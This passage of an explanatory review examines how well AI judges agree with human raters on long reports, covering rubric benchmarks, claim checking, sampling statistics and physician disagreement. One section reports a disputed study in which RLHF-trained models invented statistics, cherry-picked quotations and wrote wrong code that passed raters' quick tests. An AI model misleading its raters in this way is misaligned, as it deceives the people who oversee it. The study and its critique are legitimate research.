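4. The researchers calculated macro-F1 between the grader and the physicians, and between each physician and the others.

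GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, where random verdicts would get about 0.5 or less. It scored higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes, so it was about as good as a typical physician at this task. That is a modest standard, because physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The test covered only the 34 general criteria. Most of the other criteria apply to a single conversation, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at grading those.

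### Criteria that leave little to interpret

Agreement is higher when a criterion states exactly what the output must contain. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on 144 questions, with about 300 criteria for each. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria from links between Wikipedia articles, and each criterion requires the report to cover a specific relationship between two topics. For example, one criterion for a report on early dungeon-exploration games concerned versions of the game *Hack* for other computers and their graphical tiles. The report discussed tiles in a different game, so it did not meet the criterion.

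To check the AI judges, annotators with PhD-level training labeled 3,695 report-criterion pairs from 12 full research reports. Two people independently marked each pair as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.841. Huang and colleagues then compared three judges with the final human labels, both with all three categories and with "partially satisfied" merged into "not satisfied".

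| Judge | Macro-F1, two labels | Macro-F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Merging the labels raised every score without changing any verdicts, because confusing "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" no longer counted as an error. The merge also moved DeepSeek ahead of Qwen.

These scores are higher than HealthBench's 0.709, but this doesn't mean the judges are better than GPT-4.1. Checking whether a report mentions a relationship is easier than judging whether a clinical answer handles an emergency well. Huang and colleagues also compared the judges with labels that a third person had corrected, whereas HealthBench used individual physicians' verdicts, including their inconsistencies.

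Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, report even closer agreement on professional work. In their 200 tasks, an AI agent must interpret files such as blueprints, medical scans and maps, and usually produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Each task has about 71 criteria. The judge, also an agent, is based on GPT-6 Luna. It looks at the finished pages and runs code to inspect things like spreadsheet formulas. It does not see the original files, because the criteria already state the expected values and the allowed deviations.

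Three experts independently graded one deliverable from each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria (kappa 0.91), while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the human level. By the same figures, the judge disagreed with an expert roughly 19 times as often as another expert did, although such a low rate of human disagreement is hard to measure precisely.

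The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. It sometimes gave credit for a correct value that appeared in the file even though the agent's final answer was different. The experts graded only criteria with higher weights, and the researchers removed some redundant passes from high-scoring tasks. These choices make it less likely that easy passes inflated the agreement, but the result may not hold for minor formatting criteria.

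### What expert guidance adds to a rubric

Writing such specific criteria for every task takes work, so some researchers use one general rubric for all reports. But the judge may lack the subject knowledge to apply it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the judge both a general rubric and an expert's notes on each task.

Experts developed the rubric's 101 items from 80 existing standards for reports and academic writing. The rubric is the same for all 50 tasks, so researchers can see whether an agent has the same weakness across subjects. The tasks come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. For each task, an expert studies a question, its answer and the reasoning behind it, then rewrites the question as a request for a report without giving away the answer. The expert also lists what a good report should contain, as statements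 that the judge can compare with the text. A second expert from the same field checks the request and the list.

Suppose the task is to explain why a drug fails in some patients. A general item might require the report to cover all the main causes, but a judge that lacks knowledge of those causes could accept a confidently worded list that leaves one out. The expert's notes could name the enzyme involved and explain how a genetic variant changes its effect. The judge can then look for that explanation in the report instead of relying on its own knowledge.

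Experts write the notes once, and the judge can use them for any number of reports. This is much cheaper than having an expert grade every report. But a mistake in the notes affects every report, and a report could lose points for a valid approach the expert did not anticipate. Notes also don't guarantee better verdicts. In LongJudgeBench, rubrics and reference answers helped judges on some kinds of text but not on others.

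### When graders write their own criteria

In DRBench Pro and MKA, the human and the judge apply the same criteria, so they cannot disagree about what belongs in the rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) does not require them to use the same criteria. Its benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, contains 615 questions from business school cases. A language model turns the instructor's solution to each question into a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades open-ended answers against that rubric.

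Three people experienced in grading business cases wrote their own rubrics from the same instructor solutions. They graded each answer before seeing the automated rubric or score. The published comparison covers ten answers that all three graded. The human scores correlated with the judge's at a Spearman's ρ of 0.54, and the judge's scores were on average 6.4 percentage points higher. Human and automated scores were within ten points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human scores. On one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

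Ten answers are too few for a precise correlation. Even if the thirty human scores were independent, the plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.2 to 0.75. The design also cannot show why the judge was more lenient. It may have passed criteria that it should have failed, or its rubrics may have been easier to satisfy. Having people grade the same answers with the automated rubric would distinguish these explanations.

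After seeing the judge's rubric and reasoning, the graders found 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they rated its score as equivalent to or better than their own. This is weaker evidence than the blind comparison, because a plausible explanation can persuade graders to accept a score they would not have given. But the low agreement between the humans suggests that much of the disagreement on open-ended work is about what to give credit for. A shared rubric specifies this in advance, which is a large part of why agreement on single criteria is so high.

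### Student projects that AI graders marked down

However, a shared rubric does not guarantee similar scores. For *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade 56 projects by university students. Each project included code and a paper with an assigned length of 5 to 20 pages. The comparison with the teaching assistants' marks covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

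| Grader | Mean difference from teaching assistants, in points | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

GPT-6 Sol's average absolute error was also 48.1 points, so it must have marked essentially every project lower than the teaching assistants did. The difference is only about two points per item when spread over 22 items.

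The AI graders' averages differed from one another by up to 42 points, so at least some of them must have set the wrong standard. The teaching assistants may have been generous because they were marking students' work, some of it by people who had never written code before, but that cannot explain the differences among the AI graders.

Claude Opus 5.5's scores matched the order of the teaching assistants' marks most closely, but were 41 points too low on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores had the smallest average difference from the assistants' marks but the weakest correlation with them. A developer who only wants to rank projects could therefore prefer Opus, and might try to fix its scores by adding 41 points to each, but this correction may not carry over to other work. GPT-6 Sol marked the student projects 38 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash on average, but the two differed by only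 8 points on a strong submission written by an AI.

### Checking factual claims

Rubrics list what a report should contain, but a report can meet every criterion and still make false statements elsewhere. Claim checking instead starts from the statements in the report.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, an influential early system. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into single facts and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then discards facts irrelevant to the question, searches Google for the rest, and decides whether the results support each one.

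Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts from short biographies and found that the two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If that holds for all the disagreements, the crowd workers were wrong about at least 21% of the facts, and most of SAFE's apparent errors were errors in the human labels. SAFE may have done better partly because it could search the whole web, while the crowd workers relied on Wikipedia. The researchers were also judging their own system, and the biographies are much shorter than research reports.

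DEER extends claim checking to full reports with citations. Reports often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences, so a checker that examines only sentences with citations misses many claims. Han and colleagues use a language model to find the earlier sentences on which a claim depends, then check the claim against their sources too. If *C*(*s*) is the set of sources cited in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences on which *s* depends, the sources to check are

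*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*k*), for all sentences *k* in *R*(*s*)

One example in the DEER paper is a report on solar cells. The first sentence cites a source for the claim that certain cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next attributes the increase to the layering of different materials, without a citation. DEER links the second sentence to the first and checks it against the same source.

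Han and colleagues argue that mistakes in this linking do little harm, because the system still has to find support in the source before it accepts the claim. That is a good argument about unnecessary links, which only add a source to check, but missing links are more serious. If the system overlooks the sentence that cites the right source, it may reject a well-supported claim or never check it.

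SAFE searches the web for evidence about a claim, while DEER checks whether the report's own sources support it. The solar report also says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, but it gives no source in that sentence or any earlier one. DEER classifies the claim as having no source and does not check it against outside evidence, although a reader might want that claim checked most of all. A report can also pass DEER's check by accurately repeating a false claim from a bad source.

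### Correct criteria and a wrong total

Even if a judge decides every criterion correctly, the total can be a poor measure of quality. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports from 1 to 10, then compared several ways of calculating a total from the same criterion verdicts. The plain share of criteria met had an average Spearman correlation of 0.597 with the experts' overall ratings, compared with 0.833 for Huang and colleagues' own formula.

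The difference comes from how the formula combines related criteria. Each question has ten main directions of research, with more detailed criteria under each. A report that covers five directions fully and ignores the rest can meet the same share of criteria as one that covers half of every direction. The formula scores breadth and depth separately and takes the geometric mean, so weakness in either lowers the total. The experiment covered only 12 questions with six reports each, so the exact correlations are uncertain. But better judging cannot explain the improvement, because the verdicts were the same throughout.

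The choice of criteria can also favour one system. Claude Opus 4.8 created the questions and criteria for DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 got the highest score. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the cases, Claude Opus 5's average on them fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show whether the original benchmark favours Claude, and the rebuild changed the questions as well as the criteria. Checking individual verdicts would not reveal such a bias, because a judge can apply biased criteria correctly.

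AI graders can also give too little weight to a serious error when the rubric has no specific rule for it. Alexander inserted faults into copies of one AI-written submission and had all seven models grade each copy three times. The original scored 95% on average, and a copy with the wrong main finding in its headline scored 92%. That drop was smaller than the average difference between repeated gradings of the same work, which was almost four points. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both copies 82%. Six of the seven graders gave zero to a copy that used invented data and described it as real. The grading instructions required a zero for using generated data but had no such rule for an incorrect headline.

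The direction of the judge's errors also matters, because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other within a total, as they do in an average over many reports. MKA's judge wrongly passed 2.4% of all criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, so it overstated scores by about one point.

Even a small bias can affect a close comparison if it differs between systems. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% overall on MKA and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9%, so each missed slightly more than a quarter of the weighted criteria. If the judge wrongly passed failed criteria five percentage points more often for one model than the other, this alone could create the 1.4-point difference. The estimate of the rate of wrongful passes across all models ranges from 3.6% to 11.4%, which is too imprecise to rule out such a gap.

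Small errors matter even more when an output has to meet every criterion. A judge with an error rate of 3.8% would grade only about 6% of deliverables without a mistake on 71 criteria if its errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but Singh and colleagues still decided not to report how often models met all the criteria. Patel and colleagues do report this for business cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of criteria on average but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions, and some of the other answers may have failed only because the judge made a single error.

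### Thousands of decisions from twelve reports

Splitting reports into criteria also makes a validation study look larger than it is. DRBench Pro's 3,695 labels come from only 12 reports, and decisions about the same report are related. A judge that misunderstands one passage may get several criteria wrong, and a judge that accepts vague wording will wrongly pass many criteria in a vaguely written report.

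Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how much information such clustered data contain. With *n* labels in total, *m* labels per report and a correlation *ρ* between the judge's errors within a report, the effective number of independent labels is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The table shows the margin of error this formula gives for the 3,695 labels at several possible correlations, assuming the judge is right 90% of the time.

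| Correlation within a report | Effective number of labels | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,695 | ±1.0 |
| 0.01 | 908 | ±2.0 |
| 0.05 | 226 | ±3.9 |
| 0.10 | 117 | ±5.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, reduces the effective sample size by about 94%. Huang and colleagues partly account for the clustering by calculating macro-F1 for each report and averaging the 12 results. This keeps reports with more criteria from dominating, but the evidence still comes from only 12 reports. The benchmark compares 16 agents, so at least four had no report in the check. If the judge misreads the style of one of those agents, the check cannot detect it.

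Labeling fewer criteria on more reports would help. Spreading the same number of labels over 60 reports would raise the effective number from 226 to about 917, assuming a correlation of 0.05, and every agent could be included. But annotators would have to read five times as many reports, so the study would cost more. In any design, the margin of error should reflect the number of reports. Singh and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of single criteria, which keeps related decisions together.

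## Studies that vary the raters and what they are asked

An AI judge's measured agreement with human raters depends partly on who the raters are, how much time they get and what they are asked. Most of the evidence on full research reports comes from Hwang and colleagues' study of ScholarQA-CS2, while most of the other experiments that varied these conditions used texts of a few paragraphs or less.

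### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, through the freelance platform Upwork. For each comparison, an expert read three reports on one question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers split each ranking into three pairwise preferences and compared them with the judge's.

The experts worked under three conditions:

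- Random assignment: the researchers gave out 200 questions at random, and two experts ranked the reports on each.
- Near-experts: the four computer scientists sorted unused test questions by how close they were to their own field. Each then judged reports on five questions within or near it.
- Deep experts: all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

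Under random assignment, the experts only ranked the reports. Near-experts and deep experts first rated each report's relevance, coverage and citations.

| Condition | Questions | Pairs of reports | Agreement with judge | Instance-level τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 200 | 600 | 51.6% | 0.25 |
| Near-experts | 20 | 60 | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| Deep experts | 25 | 75 | 57.3% | 0.25 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert. They think it can assess a report as a general researcher would but cannot reproduce a specialist's verdict. This is plausible, since a specialist may notice that a report omits an important paper, while a near-expert and a judge may both rely on more general signs of quality.

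The numbers are too small to establish it, however. The judge agreed with near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 43 of 75, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 60 + 0.573 × 0.427 / 75) ≈ 0.084

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −9 to +24 points. Even if the judge agreed equally well with both groups, a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such studies. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the three pairs from one ranking share the same reports. Detecting a 7.7-point difference with 80% probability would take about 630 independent pairs per group. At 90 minutes for three pairs, that would be 315 hours of expert work for each group.

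The groups also differed in more than expertise. They judged reports on different questions, and the mathematician took part only as a deep expert. The researchers had also lost access to Elicit, one of the six systems, and replaced it with Falcon for the deep experts. The replacement probably didn't cause the lower agreement, because removing Elicit from the random-assignment data raised agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%. The questions are a more likely cause. If the systems' reports on specialised questions were closer in quality, agreement would fall no matter who judged them.

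The random-assignment result also fits the conclusion poorly. The randomly assigned experts generally knew less about their questions than the near-experts did, yet the judge agreed with them least often. The near-experts and deep experts had just rated the aspects of quality that the judge scores, which may have brought their overall preferences closer to the judge's, but the study had no condition that could test this explanation.

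### Experts who changed their minds

A follow-up study adds some support for the difference between the groups. Hwang and colleagues chose the 20 reports with the largest disagreements, ten from each group, and showed the experts 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. The experts also saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

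Near-experts switched more often, and deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The reported *p*-value is 0.004, but the test treats the 151 passages as independent even though they came from 20 reports and at most five people. Switching is also hard to interpret, because a near-expert may have recognised a mistake or may have lacked the knowledge to resist a confident explanation.

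Both groups insisted on their own verdict in only 15% to 17% of cases. The cases were the worst disagreements, so they weren't typical, but the original comparison counted all of them against the judge.

The way researchers present reports to experts also affects how well the judge appears to match them. The experts placed Elicit fifth of the six systems, and the judge placed it second. The two final rankings differ on the order of four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those four involve Elicit. Without Elicit, the system-level τ rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into the same format so that experts would not favour one system's style, and they suspect that the reformatting made Elicit's reports look worse.

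Changing the judge had a smaller effect. Six alternative runs, with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs.

### Overall preferences and specific ratings

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether an overall preference can validate a judge's scores for specific qualities. Near-experts and deep experts gave both overall preferences and verdicts on specific qualities for the same reports, so differences in expertise or questions cannot explain the result. The table combines the two groups, with 135 pairs in total.

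| Judge's score | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 27% | 50% |
| Answer recall | 25% | 59% |
| Citation precision | 51% | 50% |
| Citation recall | 47% | 58% |
| Average of all four | 61% | 62% |

For answer recall, agreement more than doubled when the experts rated coverage directly. Different numbers of ties could explain part of the increase, but the correlations also rose, from 0.00 to 0.49 for near-experts and from 0.09 to 0.21 for deep experts. The judge's recall score would have looked almost worthless if the experts had given only overall preferences.

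Citation precision did not improve, possibly because the experts and the judge had each chosen which claims to check. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran another study in which 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% on whether an individual citation supported it.

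In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. This is more useful to a developer than the agreement rate alone because it shows that the judge's citation scores are likely to be too high. However, some of the rejected claims were hard to understand, and agreement on full support rose to 75% without those from Elicit.

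### Dietitians, psychologists and lay readers

An earlier experiment compared professionals with people who had no relevant training. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). Each read pairs of answers to 25 requests in their field, one by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was the judge. The answers were chat replies and the models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current judges assess reports.

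| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Experts and judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay readers and judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay readers and judge told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge matched lay readers better because developers train language models largely on the preferences of non-experts. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to write answers with high predicted ratings.

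The evidence that the judge agrees more with lay readers than with experts is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The judge's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 requests. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result on one request per field. Across both fields, the judge agreed with lay readers on 40 of 50 requests and with experts on 31 of 50. That difference is borderline significant by a simple test (*p* ≈ 0.05). The researchers report *p* < 0.0001, which these counts cannot produce, so they may have treated individual raters' votes as independent.

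The results for specific qualities are even less certain, because each appears to be based on about ten questions. When the judge acted as a psychologist, its agreement with real psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%, a change of perhaps three questions.

The experts' written explanations are more informative. Dietitians objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and to an answer that didn't warn someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems and instead repeated details from the request or the answer.

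The experts and the judge also rated clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred short answers in simple language. One psychologist pointed out that a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find extra information worrying. But some experts preferred the longer answer when it explained the reasons for a recommendation, so a blanket instruction to favour brevity would not correct the judge.

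### Whole answers or single sentences

Researchers can also keep the same raters and change how much text they judge at once. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians assess three answers to each of 100 real patient questions, one written by a physician and two by language models. Three of the six rated each answer both as a whole and by individual sentence, for up to six sentences chosen at random. The answers averaged 106 to 170 tokens, so this is evidence about short texts.

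Agreement depended on the quality they were rating. The study reports Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random raters would use every label equally often.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer. A physician can usually check a medical statement on its own but may need the rest of the answer to see why it is there. How well an answer communicates risks is difficult to rate either way, because the rater has to think of warnings the answer should have included.

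The high kappa for correctness calls for some caution, however, because nearly every answer passed. Sentence-level correctness scores averaged about 0.97 out of 1 across the three kinds of answer. Two raters who each accepted 97% of answers at random would agree 94% of the time and have a Randolph's kappa of 0.88. The physicians' kappa was also 0.88 when the researchers combined their sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. This shows that physicians rarely objected to individual sentences, but not that they could reliably identify the incorrect ones.

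The choice of method also changed which answers scored best. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers penalised the physicians for writing less. That would be a bias if the short answers were complete, but it would be justified if they left out something important, which raters could not tell from single sentences.

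Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. To save time, the researchers tested whether rating three sentences would be enough. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six and took about half the time. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences were part of the six.

Three sentences also make up a much smaller share of a report than of a short answer. If ten of a report's 400 sentences are false, a rater who checks three at random has about a 7% chance of finding a false one, and would have to check about 27 for an even chance. Samples this small are therefore useful only for estimating averages over many reports.

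### Crowdworkers looking for bad texts

Crowdworkers are much cheaper than experts, but they can be very poor at finding bad texts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested them on short summaries of news articles. The reference ratings came from three people who had developed summarisation systems. A summary counted as bad on a given quality if it scored 3 or less out of 5.

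In the table, precision is the share of summaries flagged as bad that really were bad, and recall is the share of bad summaries that the rater flagged.

| Quality | Bad summaries | Crowd precision | Crowd recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 46% | 22% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 8% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7% | 9% | 30% | 52% | 43% |
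| Relevance | 21% | 24% | 17% | 44% | 69% |

Flagging summaries at random would give a precision equal to the share of bad summaries. The crowdworkers' precision was barely higher than this on any quality, and slightly lower on consistency. If a developer had validated GPT-4 against their ratings, most of the disagreements about bad summaries would have been the crowdworkers' errors.

GPT-4 was clearly better but still missed about half of the incoherent summaries. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore tested panels that averaged the scores of several judges. A panel of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had a macro-F1 one or two points higher than that of its best member. Averaging can help when the judges make different mistakes. For example, GPT-4 tended to penalise short summaries and Llama long ones.

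Combining three weaker models, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Prometheus (which was trained specifically for evaluation), lowered macro-F1 on three of the four qualities compared with using the best of them alone. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not help much either. Even the strong panel's gain may be smaller on new texts, because the researchers chose its members after seeing how well they performed on these summaries.

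### Wrong answers that persuade people

Raters with too little time can also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks, before and after training models with RLHF. In the first, 35 raters read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

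The researchers took the correct verdicts on the passages from raters who had no time limit, and those on the programs from extensive tests. They trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
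| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave barely more correct answers after training, but raters approved their answers more often. With training on similar arguments, the raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, so guessing between the two answers would have been more accurate.

The raters' explanations indicated what had persuaded them. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer but ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented statistics or selected quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters typically wrote.

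Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute these findings. They report major bugs in the training code that made the setup unrealistic and let a model earn high scores unusually easily without giving correct answers. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the full version of their critique, they describe their evidence as partial but argue that the bugs are enough to put the conclusions in doubt. The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

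However, the bugs do not explain why raters accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to questions and about 30% of the wrong programs even before RLHF. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the raters could not have read it all in three minutes. The pay for RealDeepResearch suggests that its raters worked at a similar pace. Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits, so their experiment cannot show how many errors more time would have prevented.

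Legal experts noticed a similar problem when language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), the strongest models wrote documents that could look professional to non-experts, but examiners who read them carefully found fundamental legal errors. Another language model's grades also differed substantially from the examiners'. This was expert opinion about one exam, not a controlled comparison of quick and careful reading.

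A judge's explanation can also sway the person checking it, as may have happened with the graders of business cases. For *BriefMe* (2025), a test of AI assistance with legal briefs, one of the paper's qualified authors reviewed ratings by legal experts and by an AI judge. On the argument completion task, this reviewer gave the judge's ratings an average score of 4.9, while the individual experts' averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3. The judge's ratings may have been more accurate, but the reviewer may also have been swayed by the justification the judge wrote for each one.

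### Choosing raters and questions

The right raters depend on what the developer wants to claim about the judge. To claim that it predicts which report ordinary customers will prefer, the developer needs customers as raters, even if specialists would choose differently. To claim that it can detect mistakes in oncology reports, the developer needs oncologists who know the type of cancer in question. Hwang and colleagues make a similar recommendation and suggest having specialists write their own questions. However, a study comparing specialists with general readers should have both groups judge the same reports, and theirs did not.

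Raters should also answer the same question as the judge, with the same instructions and material. For example, they should rate coverage if the judge scores coverage, and open the same sources for the same claims if it checks citations. Developers who also want overall preferences could collect them from a separate group, so that giving detailed ratings does not influence the raters' general impressions.

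Professionally qualified raters can still read carelessly, so developers should test them too. Developers can mix in reports with known faults and count how many faults the raters find. Raters who miss most of the faults need more time or training before their verdicts can be used to check the judge.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest using AI judges to eliminate the weakest systems and experts to compare the rest. Experts are most needed there because Hwang and colleagues' judge was much better at telling a strong system from a weak one than at choosing between the best two. But the experts also often disagreed about the best two, so choosing between them would require more than one expert's verdict on each pair.

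## How much experts disagree, and what that means for a judge's score

A judge can usually agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, although researchers often treat the agreement rate between two humans as the highest score a judge could reach. A judge that matches this rate may therefore still have a lot of room to improve. The amount of room depends on whether the experts disagree a little on every output or completely on a few.

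### Where physicians' disagreement lies

HealthBench has enough physician labels to look for the sources of disagreement, although the labels are for chat replies, not long reports. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses all 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply judged on one of the 34 general criteria. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

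Two physicians who judged the same case therefore agreed about 78% of the time. But 77% of verdicts said the reply met the criterion, so physicians who gave verdicts at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. That makes kappa only about 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divided the variance of these labels into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
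|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The small share for physicians means strict and lenient graders are a minor problem. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas assign the remaining variance to the individual case and interpret it as case-dependent disagreement plus chance. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between replies that the physicians agree on, such as when one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. A rough correction uses the disagreement rate. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or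 about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the physicians' 2.4%, disagreement within cases makes up about 59% of the label variance. Ordinary variation between good and bad replies makes up about 23%.

Some of that 59% is chance. A physician might mark the same borderline reply as acceptable in the morning and unacceptable in the afternoon, for no reason to do with the reply. Nobody knows how often this happened, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slides again repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

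The researchers also modelled disagreement and found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. That conclusion goes further than the data, which cover only 34 broad criteria. In DRBench Pro, where the criteria are much more specific, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.841.

### Unclear requests and uncertain medicine

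Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, as when a user asks about a dose without giving the patient's age. "Irreducible" uncertainty means medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
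| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. The odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, without uncertainty. An odds ratio divides one such value by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A separate set of tags recorded only whether the conversation gave enough context. Insufficient context raised disagreement from 25.8% to 35.3%, an odds ratio of 1.56.

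So physicians can agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, and they disagree more when the request is unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest closing these information gaps, but HealthBench also tests whether a model asks for missing information, and closing the gaps in those conversations would remove that test. The analysis also doesn't appear to adjust for the fact that conversations with different tags can have different criteria. The tags account for about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, no more than the criteria do, so the criteria could be responsible for part of the tags' apparent effect.

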